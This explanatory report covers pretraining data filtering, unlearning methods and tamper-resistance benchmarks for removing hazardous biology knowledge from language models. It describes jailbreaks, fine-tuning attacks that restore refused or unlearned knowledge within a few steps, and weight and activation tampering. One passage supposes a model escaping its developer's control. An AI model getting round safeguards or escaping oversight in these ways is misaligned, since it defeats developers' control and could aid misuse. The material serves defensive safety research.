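# Filtering hazardous knowledge out of pretraining data and adding capability back in chosen domains

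## What the approach is and how its success is measured

Pretraining data filtering is a safety technique for large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers remove text on a dangerous subject from the training data before training begins, so that the finished model knows too little about the subject to help much with it. Most of the work so far concerns biology, where the same facts can help people make vaccines or weapons. Because people also need those facts for good purposes, some researchers then train the missing knowledge back into particular versions of the model, which the developer can reserve for users it trusts.

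### How knowledge gets into a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that together turn a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. Training begins with pretraining, by far the longest stage. The training program feeds the model text from web pages, books and scientific papers, and at each point compares the model's prediction with the token (a word or part of a word) that actually follows. It then adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more probable, and repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. The model picks up facts through these adjustments, without anyone entering them by hand, because it cannot reliably finish the sentence "The capital of Mongolia is" unless its weights somehow encode the answer. The same is true of a sentence in a virology paper.

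Researchers call the result a base model, which only continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a much smaller dataset, such as sample conversations. In some of these conversations, the assistant refuses a request, for example one for help with a weapon.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, argue that pretraining gives a model its capabilities more or less indiscriminately, and that later stages only make them usable. On this view, refusal training changes the model's response but leaves the knowledge in its weights. Experience supports this, since people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the refusal and bring out that knowledge. Fine-tuning can also remove the protection. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, report that it can undo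 existing safeguards in several hundred steps or fewer, where a step is one update of the weights on a small batch of text. Unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model, has mostly been undone in similar ways.

This is why researchers are interested in starting earlier, with the pretraining data. EleutherAI, the research group that trained the models in that study, gives the intuition in its blog post *Deep Ignorance* that a model with no idea how to make a bomb will not help a bomb-maker much, even if it never refuses.

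### The two steps

The developer first picks a forget domain, which the model should not know about, and retain domains, in which filtering should not make it worse. Software then removes forget-domain material from the training data, and the developer trains a base model on the rest. Deciding what belongs in the forget domain takes judgement. Rathi and Radford wanted a model ignorant of medicine but good at biology, so they counted virology, neurology and human physiology as medicine, but not public health, psychiatry or pregnancy.

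The second step adds capability. In the simplest form, the developer copies the filtered base model and fine-tunes each copy on one restricted subject. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) calls this model branching. In an example from a blog post by Roland and colleagues, a vetted biosecurity laboratory gets a version that includes advanced virology, while everyone else gets a version that lacks it but is otherwise just as good.

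A developer could reach the same result by pretraining a separate model on each selection of data, but every extra combination of subjects would need a full pretraining run, and at the largest scale such runs cost too much to repeat. With branching, the developer pretrains only once but has to run several full-size models, some for only a few customers. Researchers have therefore also tried smaller additions. Adapters are small sets of added weights that can share one base model, and modules are parts of the network reserved for one subject, which the developer can switch off.

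Capability can be added back because further training can teach a filtered model what it missed, but an attacker can train a model too. If this training took few resources for everyone, filtering would protect very little. The approach therefore depends on the training taking more resources for an attacker than for the developer. Rathi and Radford expect that a developer could add the content back fairly efficiently, while an attacker would need substantial resources. The developer has an advantage because it still has the text it removed.

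### Served models and open weights

When a developer keeps the weights on its own servers, it can monitor traffic, block suspicious requests, check customers' identities and withdraw the model. Filtering is then one of several defences. Adding capability back in chosen domains is also practical, because the developer decides which accounts can use which version.

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. The developer cannot monitor or recall the copies, and any user with some hardware can fine-tune the model to stop refusing requests. Safety then depends on what knowledge the weights contain. The developer also cannot limit access to particular people, since a trusted user who downloads the virology version can pass it on. The developer therefore has to restrict the model's knowledge before release, either by publishing only the filtered model or, as Roland and colleagues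 suggest for modules, by deleting the restricted ones.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody puts in the prompt, whether its weights are open or its developer serves it. This is a weakness in an open-weight model, but O'Brien and colleagues see a possible use for it in a served model, because the developer could let only trusted users' sessions consult a restricted database. Those users would then get the capability that the second step is meant to add back, with no extra training.

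### Harmless stand-ins and WMDP-Bio

Researchers seldom test openly for real weapons knowledge, because a good set of questions and answers on it would be dangerous to publish, and outsiders could not check results based on secret data. Researchers instead use a proxy domain, a harmless subject that stands in for the dangerous one. Rathi and Radford chose medicine partly because they lacked the resources to train models large enough to show measurable dangerous capability, whereas a fairly small model can learn some medicine.

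The usual proxy for bioweapons knowledge is WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which Li and colleagues released in March 2024. Subject-matter experts developed its 1,273 multiple-choice questions, which cover six areas including dual-use virology, bioterrorism and viral vectors (the modified viruses that carry genes into cells in gene therapy). The questions cover background to weapons work but not the dangerous part. The benchmark comes with two collections of scientific papers, 24,453 on the proxy topics and 66,360 on general biology, which researchers use to build filters and to test how easily a model relearns the subject. Because the material is harmless in itself, EleutherAI could be fairly open about its data and results.

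WMDP-Bio tests factual knowledge, not whether a model could guide someone through a project, which O'Brien and colleagues note may also require handling images and using tools. A model that fails the test probably lacks background knowledge that an attacker would want, but a passing score does not by itself show that a model is dangerous.

### Scoring multiple-choice questions

Each WMDP-Bio question has four options, so the target score for a filtered model is the 25% expected from blind guessing, rather than zero. Scores between 25% and 100% overstate how much a model knows because they include correct guesses. For example, a model that knew the answers to 24% of the questions and guessed at the rest would score 43%.

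A model can also beat random guessing on WMDP-Bio without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They then gave three language models the answer options without the questions, and all three scored above 50%. All three models answered the same 405 questions correctly, so the researchers dropped those and kept the other 868 as a more robust test. Their unfiltered model scored 73% on the discarded questions and 43% on the ones they kept, so a good part of its original score came from skill at taking tests.

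Cloze scoring removes more of these clues. The researchers give the model the question followed by a single answer, record the probability the model assigns to that answer, and repeat this for the other three. The answer with the highest probability, after correcting for length, counts as the model's choice. The correction is needed because longer answers have more tokens and so tend to have a lower total probability. Because the options never appear together, the model cannot compare them. Chance is still 25%, but the test is harder. It also does not suit every question, and O'Brien and colleagues had to leave out 197, such as those with "all of the above" among the options.

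A low score could also mean that the filter had removed so many multiple-choice quizzes that the model never learned the format. To check, the same researchers gave a filtered and an unfiltered model extra training on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, excluding biology. Both improved by about two percentage points on the robust test, but the gap of roughly ten points between them remained, so unfamiliarity with the format did not explain it.

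### Loss, compute slowdown and compute ratio

Small models do so badly on exams of this kind, filtered or not, that their scores can't show whether the filter worked. Loss on held-out text is a finer measure. Researchers keep some text from a domain out of training, run the model over it and record the probability the model gave to each token that came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. A probability of one half contributes 0.69 and one in a hundred contributes 4.6, so a lower loss means the model predicts the text better. A successful filter raises the loss on the forget domain and leaves it unchanged on the retain domains.

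How significant a 10% higher loss is depends on how fast loss falls with compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training. Typically, loss is proportional to compute raised to a small negative power. If the exponent is −0.1, a model would reach a 10% higher loss with 2.6 times less compute. If it is −0.05, the figure is 6.7 times less. Researchers therefore convert losses into compute before comparing domains or model sizes.

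Compute slowdown is one such conversion. Rathi and Radford train a series of unfiltered models of increasing size and plot loss against compute. They take the filtered model's loss on the forget domain and read off how much compute an unfiltered model would need to match it. The slowdown is the filtered model's compute divided by that amount:

slowdown = compute of the filtered model ÷ compute an unfiltered model needs for the same loss

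For the largest model, with medical tokens removed, the ratio was more than 7,000, meaning that the filtered model does as well on medicine as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the compute. If training the filtered model took 7,000 hours on some machine, an unfiltered model would match it on medicine within an hour, while being far worse at everything else. An attacker who has the filtered model needs only to fine-tune it, so the ratio does not measure how much compute an attack would take.

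Roland and colleagues use a related measure, the compute ratio. They record an unfiltered model's loss about a hundred times during training, fit a curve to these values and find the point at which that model had the same loss as the model being tested. The ratio is that point as a fraction of the whole run. A value of 1 means the tested model matches the finished unfiltered model, and 0.5 means it matches that model halfway through training. The ideal is 0 on the forget domain and at least 1 elsewhere.

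In practice the ratio cannot reach zero, because training on ordinary English helps a model with any subject. In an experiment on children's stories, filtered models still had a ratio of 0.65 on stories about deadlines, even though the filter had removed that topic. A ratio of 0.5 does not convert exactly to a slowdown of 2, because the slowdown is calculated from separate models of different sizes, while the ratio is calculated from earlier stages of a single model the same size as the filtered one.

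Both measures are relative. A larger filtered model can fall further behind its unfiltered counterpart and still know more about the filtered subject than a smaller filtered model does, a pattern Roland and colleagues report. Assessing the risk of misuse therefore requires measuring what the filtered model can do, as well as how far it trails the unfiltered one.

### How much fine-tuning restores the capability

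Tamper resistance is the amount of fine-tuning, or other modification, that it takes to give a model the capability its developer withheld. Rathi and Radford fine-tune the filtered model on medical text until its loss equals the unfiltered model's, and count the tokens. Other researchers set a token budget and measure how much of the capability the model recovers. Roland and colleagues allow about half a million tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues allow about 305 million over 10,000 steps, roughly 600 times as many. A claim that a model "resists fine-tuning" therefore means little without the budget. Even the same budget doesn't test all models equally, because half a million tokens is a much smaller share of a large model's training than of a small one's.

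EleutherAI says "resistance" rather than "robustness" because it expects that enough good data would restore the knowledge in any filtered model. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run a hundred could probably run more. They put more hope in the scarcity of data. Li and colleagues say the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. Text on real weapons would presumably be harder to assemble than a harmless proxy. A test of resistance also covers only the attacks the researchers thought to try, and a better attack may need fewer steps or less data.

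### Precision and recall

All of these results depend on the filter, which can go wrong by missing hazardous text or by removing harmless text. Recall is the share of the hazardous text that the filter catches. Precision is the share of the removed text that really was hazardous. Take an invented corpus of 1,000 documents, 50 of them hazardous, and two filters:

| | Lenient filter | Strict filter |
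|---|---|---|
| Documents removed | 50 | 140 |
| Hazardous documents removed | 40 | 49 |
| Harmless documents removed | 10 | 91 |
| Hazardous documents left in | 10 | 1 |
| Precision | 80% | 35% |
| Recall | 80% | 98% |

The strict filter catches nine more hazardous documents than the weak one, but it also removes 81 more harmless ones. The two are often the same program, which scores each document and removes those above a threshold the developer chooses. When O'Brien and colleagues raised the threshold of one classifier from 0.0105 to 0.5, the share of documents it removed from the last portion of their training data fell from about 5% to 2%. A developer can also make a filter stricter by having it cover more subjects. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), where the aim was to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, the weak filter removed only the biology articles, and the strict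 one also removed those on medicine, chemistry and earth science.

Rathi and Radford mostly set their threshold to maximise the F1 score, a kind of average that gives precision and recall equal weight. This is fair for comparing methods, but a developer worried about weapons might well choose differently. In the invented corpus, the lenient filter has a higher F1 than the strict one (0.80 against 0.52), even though it leaves ten times as many hazardous documents in the training data. O'Brien and colleagues chose to risk removing too much rather than too little.

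## Early filtering of toxic text and the first proposals to exclude dangerous knowledge

### Word lists and blocked websites

Developers filtered pretraining data for years before anyone tried to keep a model from learning virology. The early filters targeted toxic text (insults, slurs, threats and obscenity) because models trained on it learn to produce it. Audits of the filters used from 2019 to 2024 gave the first evidence of how removing one kind of text affects a model.

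The best-documented example is C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a collection of English web pages from April 2019 that Google used to train its T5 model. Its makers dropped any page containing a word from a public list of "bad" words, compiled to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared the corpus with and without this step. The filter removed about 30 million of 395 million documents, or 8% of the documents and 21% of the text. The removed documents were on average more than three times as long as the others, presumably because a long document has more chances to contain a listed word.

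The blocklist mostly removed text it was not meant to catch. When Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 removed documents into 50 groups by vocabulary, only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Other groups covered medicine, science, law or politics. The list also removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only about 6% of those in white-aligned English. The researchers advised against using such lists.

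Some developers blocked whole websites instead. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a blocklist of 4.6 million domains, combined with a score for suspicious words in a page's URL. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes blocking sites where listed expressions appeared too often. The corpus's developers accepted that this would exclude many harmless sites because they cared more about recall than precision.

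### Classifiers and their side effects

A word list can't catch an insult made of ordinary words, so researchers also used classifiers, which learn from examples that people have labelled. They usually chose Perspective API, a tool from Google's sister company Jigsaw that scores from 0 to 1 how likely a text is to be toxic. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues used it to filter C4 at several thresholds and trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on what was left. The strictest filter kept only 22% of the documents.

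The researchers tested the models on *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a set of 100,000 text openings, and had each model continue each opening 25 times. With a toxic opening, the chance of at least one toxic continuation was 87% for the ordinary model and 41% for the model trained on the most strictly filtered data. Filtering the ordinary model's output worked better. When the researchers drew up to four continuations from it and had another classifier pick an acceptable one, the chance fell to 31%. Output filtering only helps when people use the model through a service that applies the filter.

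The strictest training filter also made the model worse in general, with a loss about equal to that of an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. Loss rose by 7% on the least toxic documents and 34% on the most toxic, and more on text about women and marginalised ethnic groups than on comparable text about men and European Americans. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) reports similar harm to African American English from methods applied after pretraining, and points to toxicity datasets in which the dialect is correlated with the label "toxic". The toxicity scores also became less reliable. Human raters judged most of the filtered models' high-scoring outputs harmless, and 30% of the outputs that Perspective API flagged from the model trained with the strictest filter contained the word "gay".

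Having less data might explain some of the general damage, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on differently selected data. A toxicity filter that kept 61% of C4 lowered average question-answering scores by 2.7%, which the researchers say may be due to the smaller dataset. But when they filtered for writing quality instead, scores rose slightly, even though only 46% of the data remained. Books may be part of the explanation, since they were among the best-written and most toxic material in another corpus the team examined.

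The toxicity filters also made models worse at recognising toxic text, even after Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned every model on that task. The models that did best were trained on data with the least toxic documents removed. A company that wants a model to moderate its forum may therefore want to keep toxic text that a chatbot maker would remove.

These were small models and fairly crude filters, so the error rates don't carry over to a modern filter for weapons knowledge. But it is still difficult to tell a dangerous document from a harmless one on the same subject. A word list for sexual content removed medical pages, and a careless filter for bioweapons could just as easily remove papers on vaccines.

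### The early case for excluding dangerous knowledge

As public interest in AI risk grew, some people concerned about catastrophe proposed filtering out text that could teach models dangerous capabilities, instead of bad language. Their early examples came mainly from computer security, where they would exclude text about known software flaws, ways to exploit them and the tools attackers use. They thought a small classifier could find most of this text, and that missing some would be acceptable because language models need many examples to learn something well.

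Proponents of excluding hacking knowledge expected models to lose little usefulness, since most people never ask a model to break into a computer and the subject seemed narrow enough to remove without harming other abilities. Companies would also have selfish reasons to filter, such as avoiding lawsuits and bad publicity, and if the practice spread, regulators could write it into law. Someone who wanted the missing capability would have to train an advanced model, or get the weights of one and fine-tune it, which takes skill, money and time.

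The argument also covered models that act against their developers' wishes. A model that knows nothing about hacking is less able to escape its developer's control, unless it can look up the techniques or invent them. Proponents expected models that could do either to arrive later than the other dangers, so they thought filtering would give safety researchers more time.

Some people need the excluded knowledge, including scientists, militaries and the security testers whom companies pay to attack their own systems. Under the proposal, these groups would train their own narrow models. On this view, a model that knows about software flaws and little else would be less dangerous than a general model with the same knowledge.

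Parts of this case look weak. A security tester's model has to read code, follow instructions and understand a company's network, so a very narrow model might not be much use, and a useful one would need to repeat much of the expensive general training. Roland and colleagues later avoided that problem by branching from one filtered general model, but this gives up the supposed safety advantage of narrowness, because the result is a capable general model with the dangerous knowledge added.

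Deciding what counts as dangerous knowledge is also difficult. Proponents were unsure whether to exclude the source code of programs that attackers often target, because programming assistants ordinarily train on such code too. The hope that models could not look up excluded information now seems less justified, since the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues could use such information when it was in the prompt, where a search tool could put it.

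### Two studies in which filtering backfired

In 2025 two groups reported that removing harmful text could make a model's behaviour worse. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 and trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of it. They then gave each model the same instruction training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests, and all the models refused well afterwards. Next, they fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, which are unrelated to safety but known to weaken refusals, and measured how often each model complied with harmful requests.

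| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only text scored 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus milder harmful text rewritten as educational material | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals based on the worst text | 25.1% |
| The same, plus lessons on why such content is harmful | 20.0% |

The model trained only on the safest text did worse than the one trained on everything. Maini and colleagues think it had not learned how to respond to unsafe patterns because it had never seen any. The improvement from the rewritten text fits this explanation, but the later improvements are weaker evidence for it because refusals and moral lessons teach the desired behaviour directly. The figure fell to 8.4% when the researchers also marked harmful passages with a warning tag during pretraining and steered the finished model away from text likely to produce the tag.

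Filtering barely reduced this model's general ability. It averaged 42.7% on nine standard tests, against 42.8% for the model trained on raw text. The five-point rise in harmful answers is also much smaller than the improvement from the added data, so the study supports replacing harmful text with something useful more strongly than it supports leaving harmful text in.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and added toxic text on purpose. They trained versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum notorious for abuse. The share of 4chan text in the training data ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and they trained two models on each mixture to reduce the effect of chance.

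Their reasoning concerns how a model represents ideas. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A model has more concepts than dimensions to put them in, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept:

entanglement of *i* = the largest value of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all other concepts *j*

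Here *v*ᵢ and *v*ⱼ are the two directions, each scaled to length one. The value is 0 if a concept's direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. In a toy model with 12 concepts and only four dimensions, a rare concept became less entangled as the researchers added more data about it. If the same holds for toxicity, a model trained on more toxic text should have a less entangled direction for it, and a developer could suppress that direction with little effect on other concepts.

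They tried this with activation steering, which shifts the activations away from the toxic direction while the model writes. The table gives toxicity on a scale of 0 to 100 for prompts from the ToxiGen test, along with loss on ordinary web text.

| | Clean data: toxicity | Clean data: loss | 10% 4chan: toxicity | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
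| Medium steering | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained partly on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model under strong steering, and it lost far less of its general ability. The benefit depended on the steering method. Ordinary fine-tuning on good examples brought toxicity to nearly the same level in both models, 37.6 for the one trained on 10% 4chan data and 39.3 for the clean one. Training on human-style preferences between answers brought it to 27.4 and 38.9, respectively. Steering began to work less well again when 4chan made up more than 10% of the data.

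The evidence on jailbreaks is weaker. An automated attack succeeded on 80% of 200 harmful prompts against the clean model and 82% against the 10% model. Strong steering reduced these rates to 46% and 38.5%, a difference of 15 prompts that could be chance. Strong steering also damaged the 10% model's language more than the clean model's, so some attacks may have failed because the model no longer wrote well enough to answer.

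### Knowledge and propensity

Both results seem to conflict with those of O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered models stayed largely ignorant of the missing biology even after long fine-tuning. The same team retested models from *Safety Pretraining* and found that filtering had not made them consistently more resistant to fine-tuning. The team tentatively suggests that filtering might protect against unwanted knowledge without doing much about unwanted propensities, or tendencies to behave in a certain way. On this explanation, a model can be rude or willing to help with harmful requests without having any precise information, but it can't easily work out scientific facts if it hasn't read the few documents that contain them.

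The older experiments mostly fit this idea. Welbl and colleagues removed 78% of their documents, but their model still often produced toxic text when a prompt led towards it. In *Safety Pretraining*, fine-tuning on mathematics problems was enough to weaken refusals, although the problems contained no harmful information. Recognising toxic language is closer to knowledge, since it depends on having seen the relevant slurs and stereotypes, and the filtered models were still worse at it after fine-tuning.

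Filtering affects propensities too, though, since it roughly halved the rate of toxic continuations in the DeepMind experiments of Welbl and colleagues. The 2025 studies also differed in model size, training data and, above all, what they counted as failure. Maini and colleagues counted a model as unsafe if it went along with a harmful request, while O'Brien's team tested whether it knew the right answers. A model that agrees to give weapon instructions but gives useless ones would therefore count as unsafe on the first test but not on the second. Much of the apparent conflict may come from this difference. A fairer comparison would remove both toxic text and specialist biology from one corpus and run both kinds of test on the same model.

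If the explanation is right, it also applies to the early proposal about computer security. A filter could remove precise facts, such as the details of a particular flaw. But much of an attacker's skill is ordinary programming put to a bad use, which a model can learn from millions of harmless documents, so specialist virology looks like a better candidate for filtering than hacking.

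## Unlearning after training and why it proved reversible

### The appeal of acting late

Much of the early work on removing dangerous knowledge from models started with models that had already been trained. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) considered filtering the pretraining data, but objected that most users have no say over that data and that a customer can restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. A company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its servers could instead run unlearning on each customer's version before serving it.

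Unlearning also takes far less text and compute than pretraining. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used 1,600 short passages, or at most about 820,000 tokens, to unlearn biology from a model with eight billion parameters. The difference matters most when a developer discovers after release that its model has hazardous knowledge. Filtering would then mean pretraining again, which *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes as often prohibitively expensive.

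A developer that uses unlearning still has the original model. Li and colleagues suggested serving the unlearned version to ordinary users and the original to approved ones, such as virologists and security testers. A developer that filters its pretraining data has to train the missing knowledge back in for those approved users.

### How RMU works

The most obvious unlearning method is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by raising the model's loss on dangerous text instead of lowering it. This tends to wreck unrelated abilities too, so researchers usually add ordinary training on harmless text to limit the damage. They call the combination gradient difference.

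RMU works on the model's activations instead of its answers. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which takes the activations of the previous layer and computes new ones. RMU trains the model so that dangerous text produces meaningless activations at one chosen layer, while harmless text produces the same activations as before. The quantity that training minimises has two parts:

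total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

forget loss = average of ‖h_new(x) − c·u‖² over dangerous texts x

retain loss = average of ‖h_new(x) − h_old(x)‖² over harmless texts x

Here h_new and h_old are the activations at the chosen layer in the model being trained and in a frozen copy of the original. The vector u is a fixed random direction, c sets how far along it the activations should go, and α sets how much weight harmless text gets. When the trained model processes a question about virology, its later layers receive something close to noise, with little information they can use to produce an answer.

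Li and colleagues also describe Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT), a version with the same retain loss but a less arbitrary target. They prompt the original model as a novice in, for example, bioterrorism and again as an expert, then subtract the expert activations from the novice ones. CUT pushes the activations for dangerous text in that direction, towards the novice. It computes the loss at a single layer and updates only that layer and the two before it, which saves memory.

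CUT lowered the WMDP-Bio score of Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model, from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to chance. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The best of three older methods lowered the WMDP-Bio score only to 45.2%. On the larger Yi-34B, CUT lowered the WMDP-Bio score from 76.3% to 30.9%, and the MMLU score fell by about four points.

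The method was less precise on topics near the forget domain. Zephyr kept its knowledge of college biology but lost much of its introductory virology, which students and doctors need. Li and colleagues had used Wikipedia articles as the harmless text, so nothing in training showed which virology to keep. They had also collected general biology papers for this purpose, but CUT worked better when the harmless text was quite different from the dangerous text, since similar text could teach the model what it was supposed to forget.

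The WMDP Benchmark gave some reason to think that CUT, the unlearning method it introduced, had removed the knowledge. Simple classifiers trained to read answers off the unlearned model's activations did little better than chance. An automated search for jailbreaks, run on one question from each of two subjects, succeeded on the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps but got only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500. The paper acknowledged, however, that CUT did not stop people from retraining an open-weight model to recover the knowledge.

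### Circuit breaking and training against tampering

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduced circuit breaking, which is meant to stop harmful answers of all kinds, including ones the model has already begun in response to a jailbreak. The main form of the method, representation rerouting, resembles RMU but has no fixed target for the activations. It trains the model until the activations for harmful text no longer point in their original direction, while a second loss term keeps the activations for harmless text in place. If the model starts to write something harmful, its activations shift and the answer becomes incoherent. O'Brien and colleagues later combined this method with data filtering.

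RMU and circuit breaking do not prepare a model for an attacker who changes its weights. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, a method that does. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attack by fine-tuning the model on the forbidden subject and checks how much of that knowledge it recovers. The developer then adjusts the pre-attack weights so that the same attack would recover less, while also training the model to keep its other abilities. Simulating attacks throughout training takes far more compute than RMU. TAR's developers concluded that it was the first method to withstand the range of attacks they considered.

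### Testing whether facts had left the weights

A model can fail to give an answer without having lost it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, started by defining the difference. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, a model trained on the news would have had slightly different weights. Unlearning has removed the date only if the weights afterwards give no clue as to which year was right:

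I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here, θ is the weights before unlearning, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and Y is the correct answer. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

Nobody can compute this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger designed a test to approximate it. They collected facts, such as the years of unrelated events, where knowing some doesn't help in guessing the others, and unlearned all of them from Meta's Llama 3 8B. They then retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on the other 157. If unlearning had removed those 157 from the model, it should still have had to guess them after retraining.

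For facts learned in pretraining, the unlearned model recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. If the original scored 75%, the unlearned model would score at least 66%, against 25% from guessing. This held for dates, general academic questions and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions, and for all three unlearning methods (RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers). These figures come from models whose general accuracy had dropped by no more than 5%. Even when Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the material the model should have kept fell to 25%, retraining still brought back most of the dates.

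The exception was a set of invented birthdays, which Deeb and Roger had taught the model by fine-tuning shortly before unlearning. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the model recovered less than 35% of its original accuracy, most of which could be guessing. The recovery rate after RMU was still high. They suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse. Testing unlearning on newly taught facts may therefore overestimate how well it works on knowledge from pretraining.

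A model that had never seen any of the birthdays scored at most 31.2% on some of them after retraining on the others, so the retraining was not revealing the answers. But the test can only prove that knowledge is still there, because a method that hid each fact in a different part of the network might pass without removing anything. The test also requires independent facts, so it cannot show whether a model has lost a skill such as programming.

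### Eight methods under attack

Che and colleagues compared more methods and attacks, all on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They applied eight unlearning methods to the model, saved eight versions from different stages of training with each method, and added a TAR model released by its developers, for 65 models in total. They tried to recover the biology knowledge with five attacks that change only the prompt and six that tamper with the model's activations or weights. The table shows results for the best version from some of the methods. The conversation score, on a scale from 0 to 1, comes from MT-Bench, a test of longer answers.

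| | WMDP-Bio before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | MMLU | Conversation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 64% | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 52% | 0.13 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 59% | 0.68 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 61% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 54% | 0.12 |

Before any attack, circuit breaking looks nearly perfect. Che and colleagues rated each method with an unlearning score:

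unlearning score = (fall in WMDP-Bio − fall in general ability) ÷ (original WMDP-Bio − 25%)

A score of 1 means that the model does no better than guessing in the forget domain and performs as well as before on everything else. Circuit breaking scored 0.96, RMU 0.84 and TAR 0.09. But tampering restored 40 of the 44 points that the circuit-breaking model had lost on WMDP-Bio, and 31 of the 44 that the RMU model had lost.

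The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 points. By comparison, O'Brien and colleagues later tested filtered models with 10,000 steps. TAR was resistant, and only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised its score by more than ten points. But the TAR model could barely hold a conversation, so its resistance was of little practical use.

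Unlearning did much better against prompts. None of the five prompt attacks got the circuit-breaking model above 28%, which suggests that unlearning could help protect a served model that customers can't fine-tune. But Deeb and Roger note that people have jailbroken RMU models with handwritten prompts, even though many automated attacks failed. Che and colleagues recommend also testing served models with fine-tuning, as a cautious estimate of what undiscovered prompts might achieve. On 64 of their 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. When the UK government's AI Security Institute supplied prompt attacks that most of the team had not seen, fine-tuning still did at least as well on 60 of the models.

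All 65 models came from the same original model, so other model families may behave differently. Some attacks used biology papers or questions from the WMDP-Bio test, so part of the improvement could be new learning. New learning is unlikely to explain a jump of 25 points after one step, and Deeb and Roger's test largely rules it out by checking facts that the retraining data did not contain.

### Suppressed or removed

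The usual explanation for such results, given in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., 2025), is that unlearning tends to mask a capability and leave the underlying mechanisms largely intact. This seems especially plausible for RMU, because training can scramble activations at one layer without erasing facts stored elsewhere in the network. Barez and colleagues also cite an analysis that attributes much of RMU's effect to noise added to the activations when the model detects dangerous text. On that account, RMU mainly adds something like an off switch, which fine-tuning only has to disable to restore the capability.

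If so, almost any further training might bring the knowledge back, even training on another subject. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an experiment in which fine-tuning on just ten unrelated examples restored most of the dangerous capability in an RMU model. Those examples could not have taught the model virology, so the knowledge must still have been in its weights.

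Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested the idea more directly in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* by giving unlearning an ideal target. They trained a small model, with about 100 million parameters, on English and Korean, and another of the same design on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on text in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to copy the same predictions.

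All three models now seemed equally unable to use Korean. But when Lee and colleagues fine-tuned them on Korean for 500 steps, or about eight million tokens, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two, which learned at about the same rate. A similar experiment, with multiplication and division as the forget domain, gave the same result. Two models can therefore give nearly the same answers even though one would relearn a lost ability much faster. This is a serious problem for any method that only trains a model to behave as if it lacked the ability.

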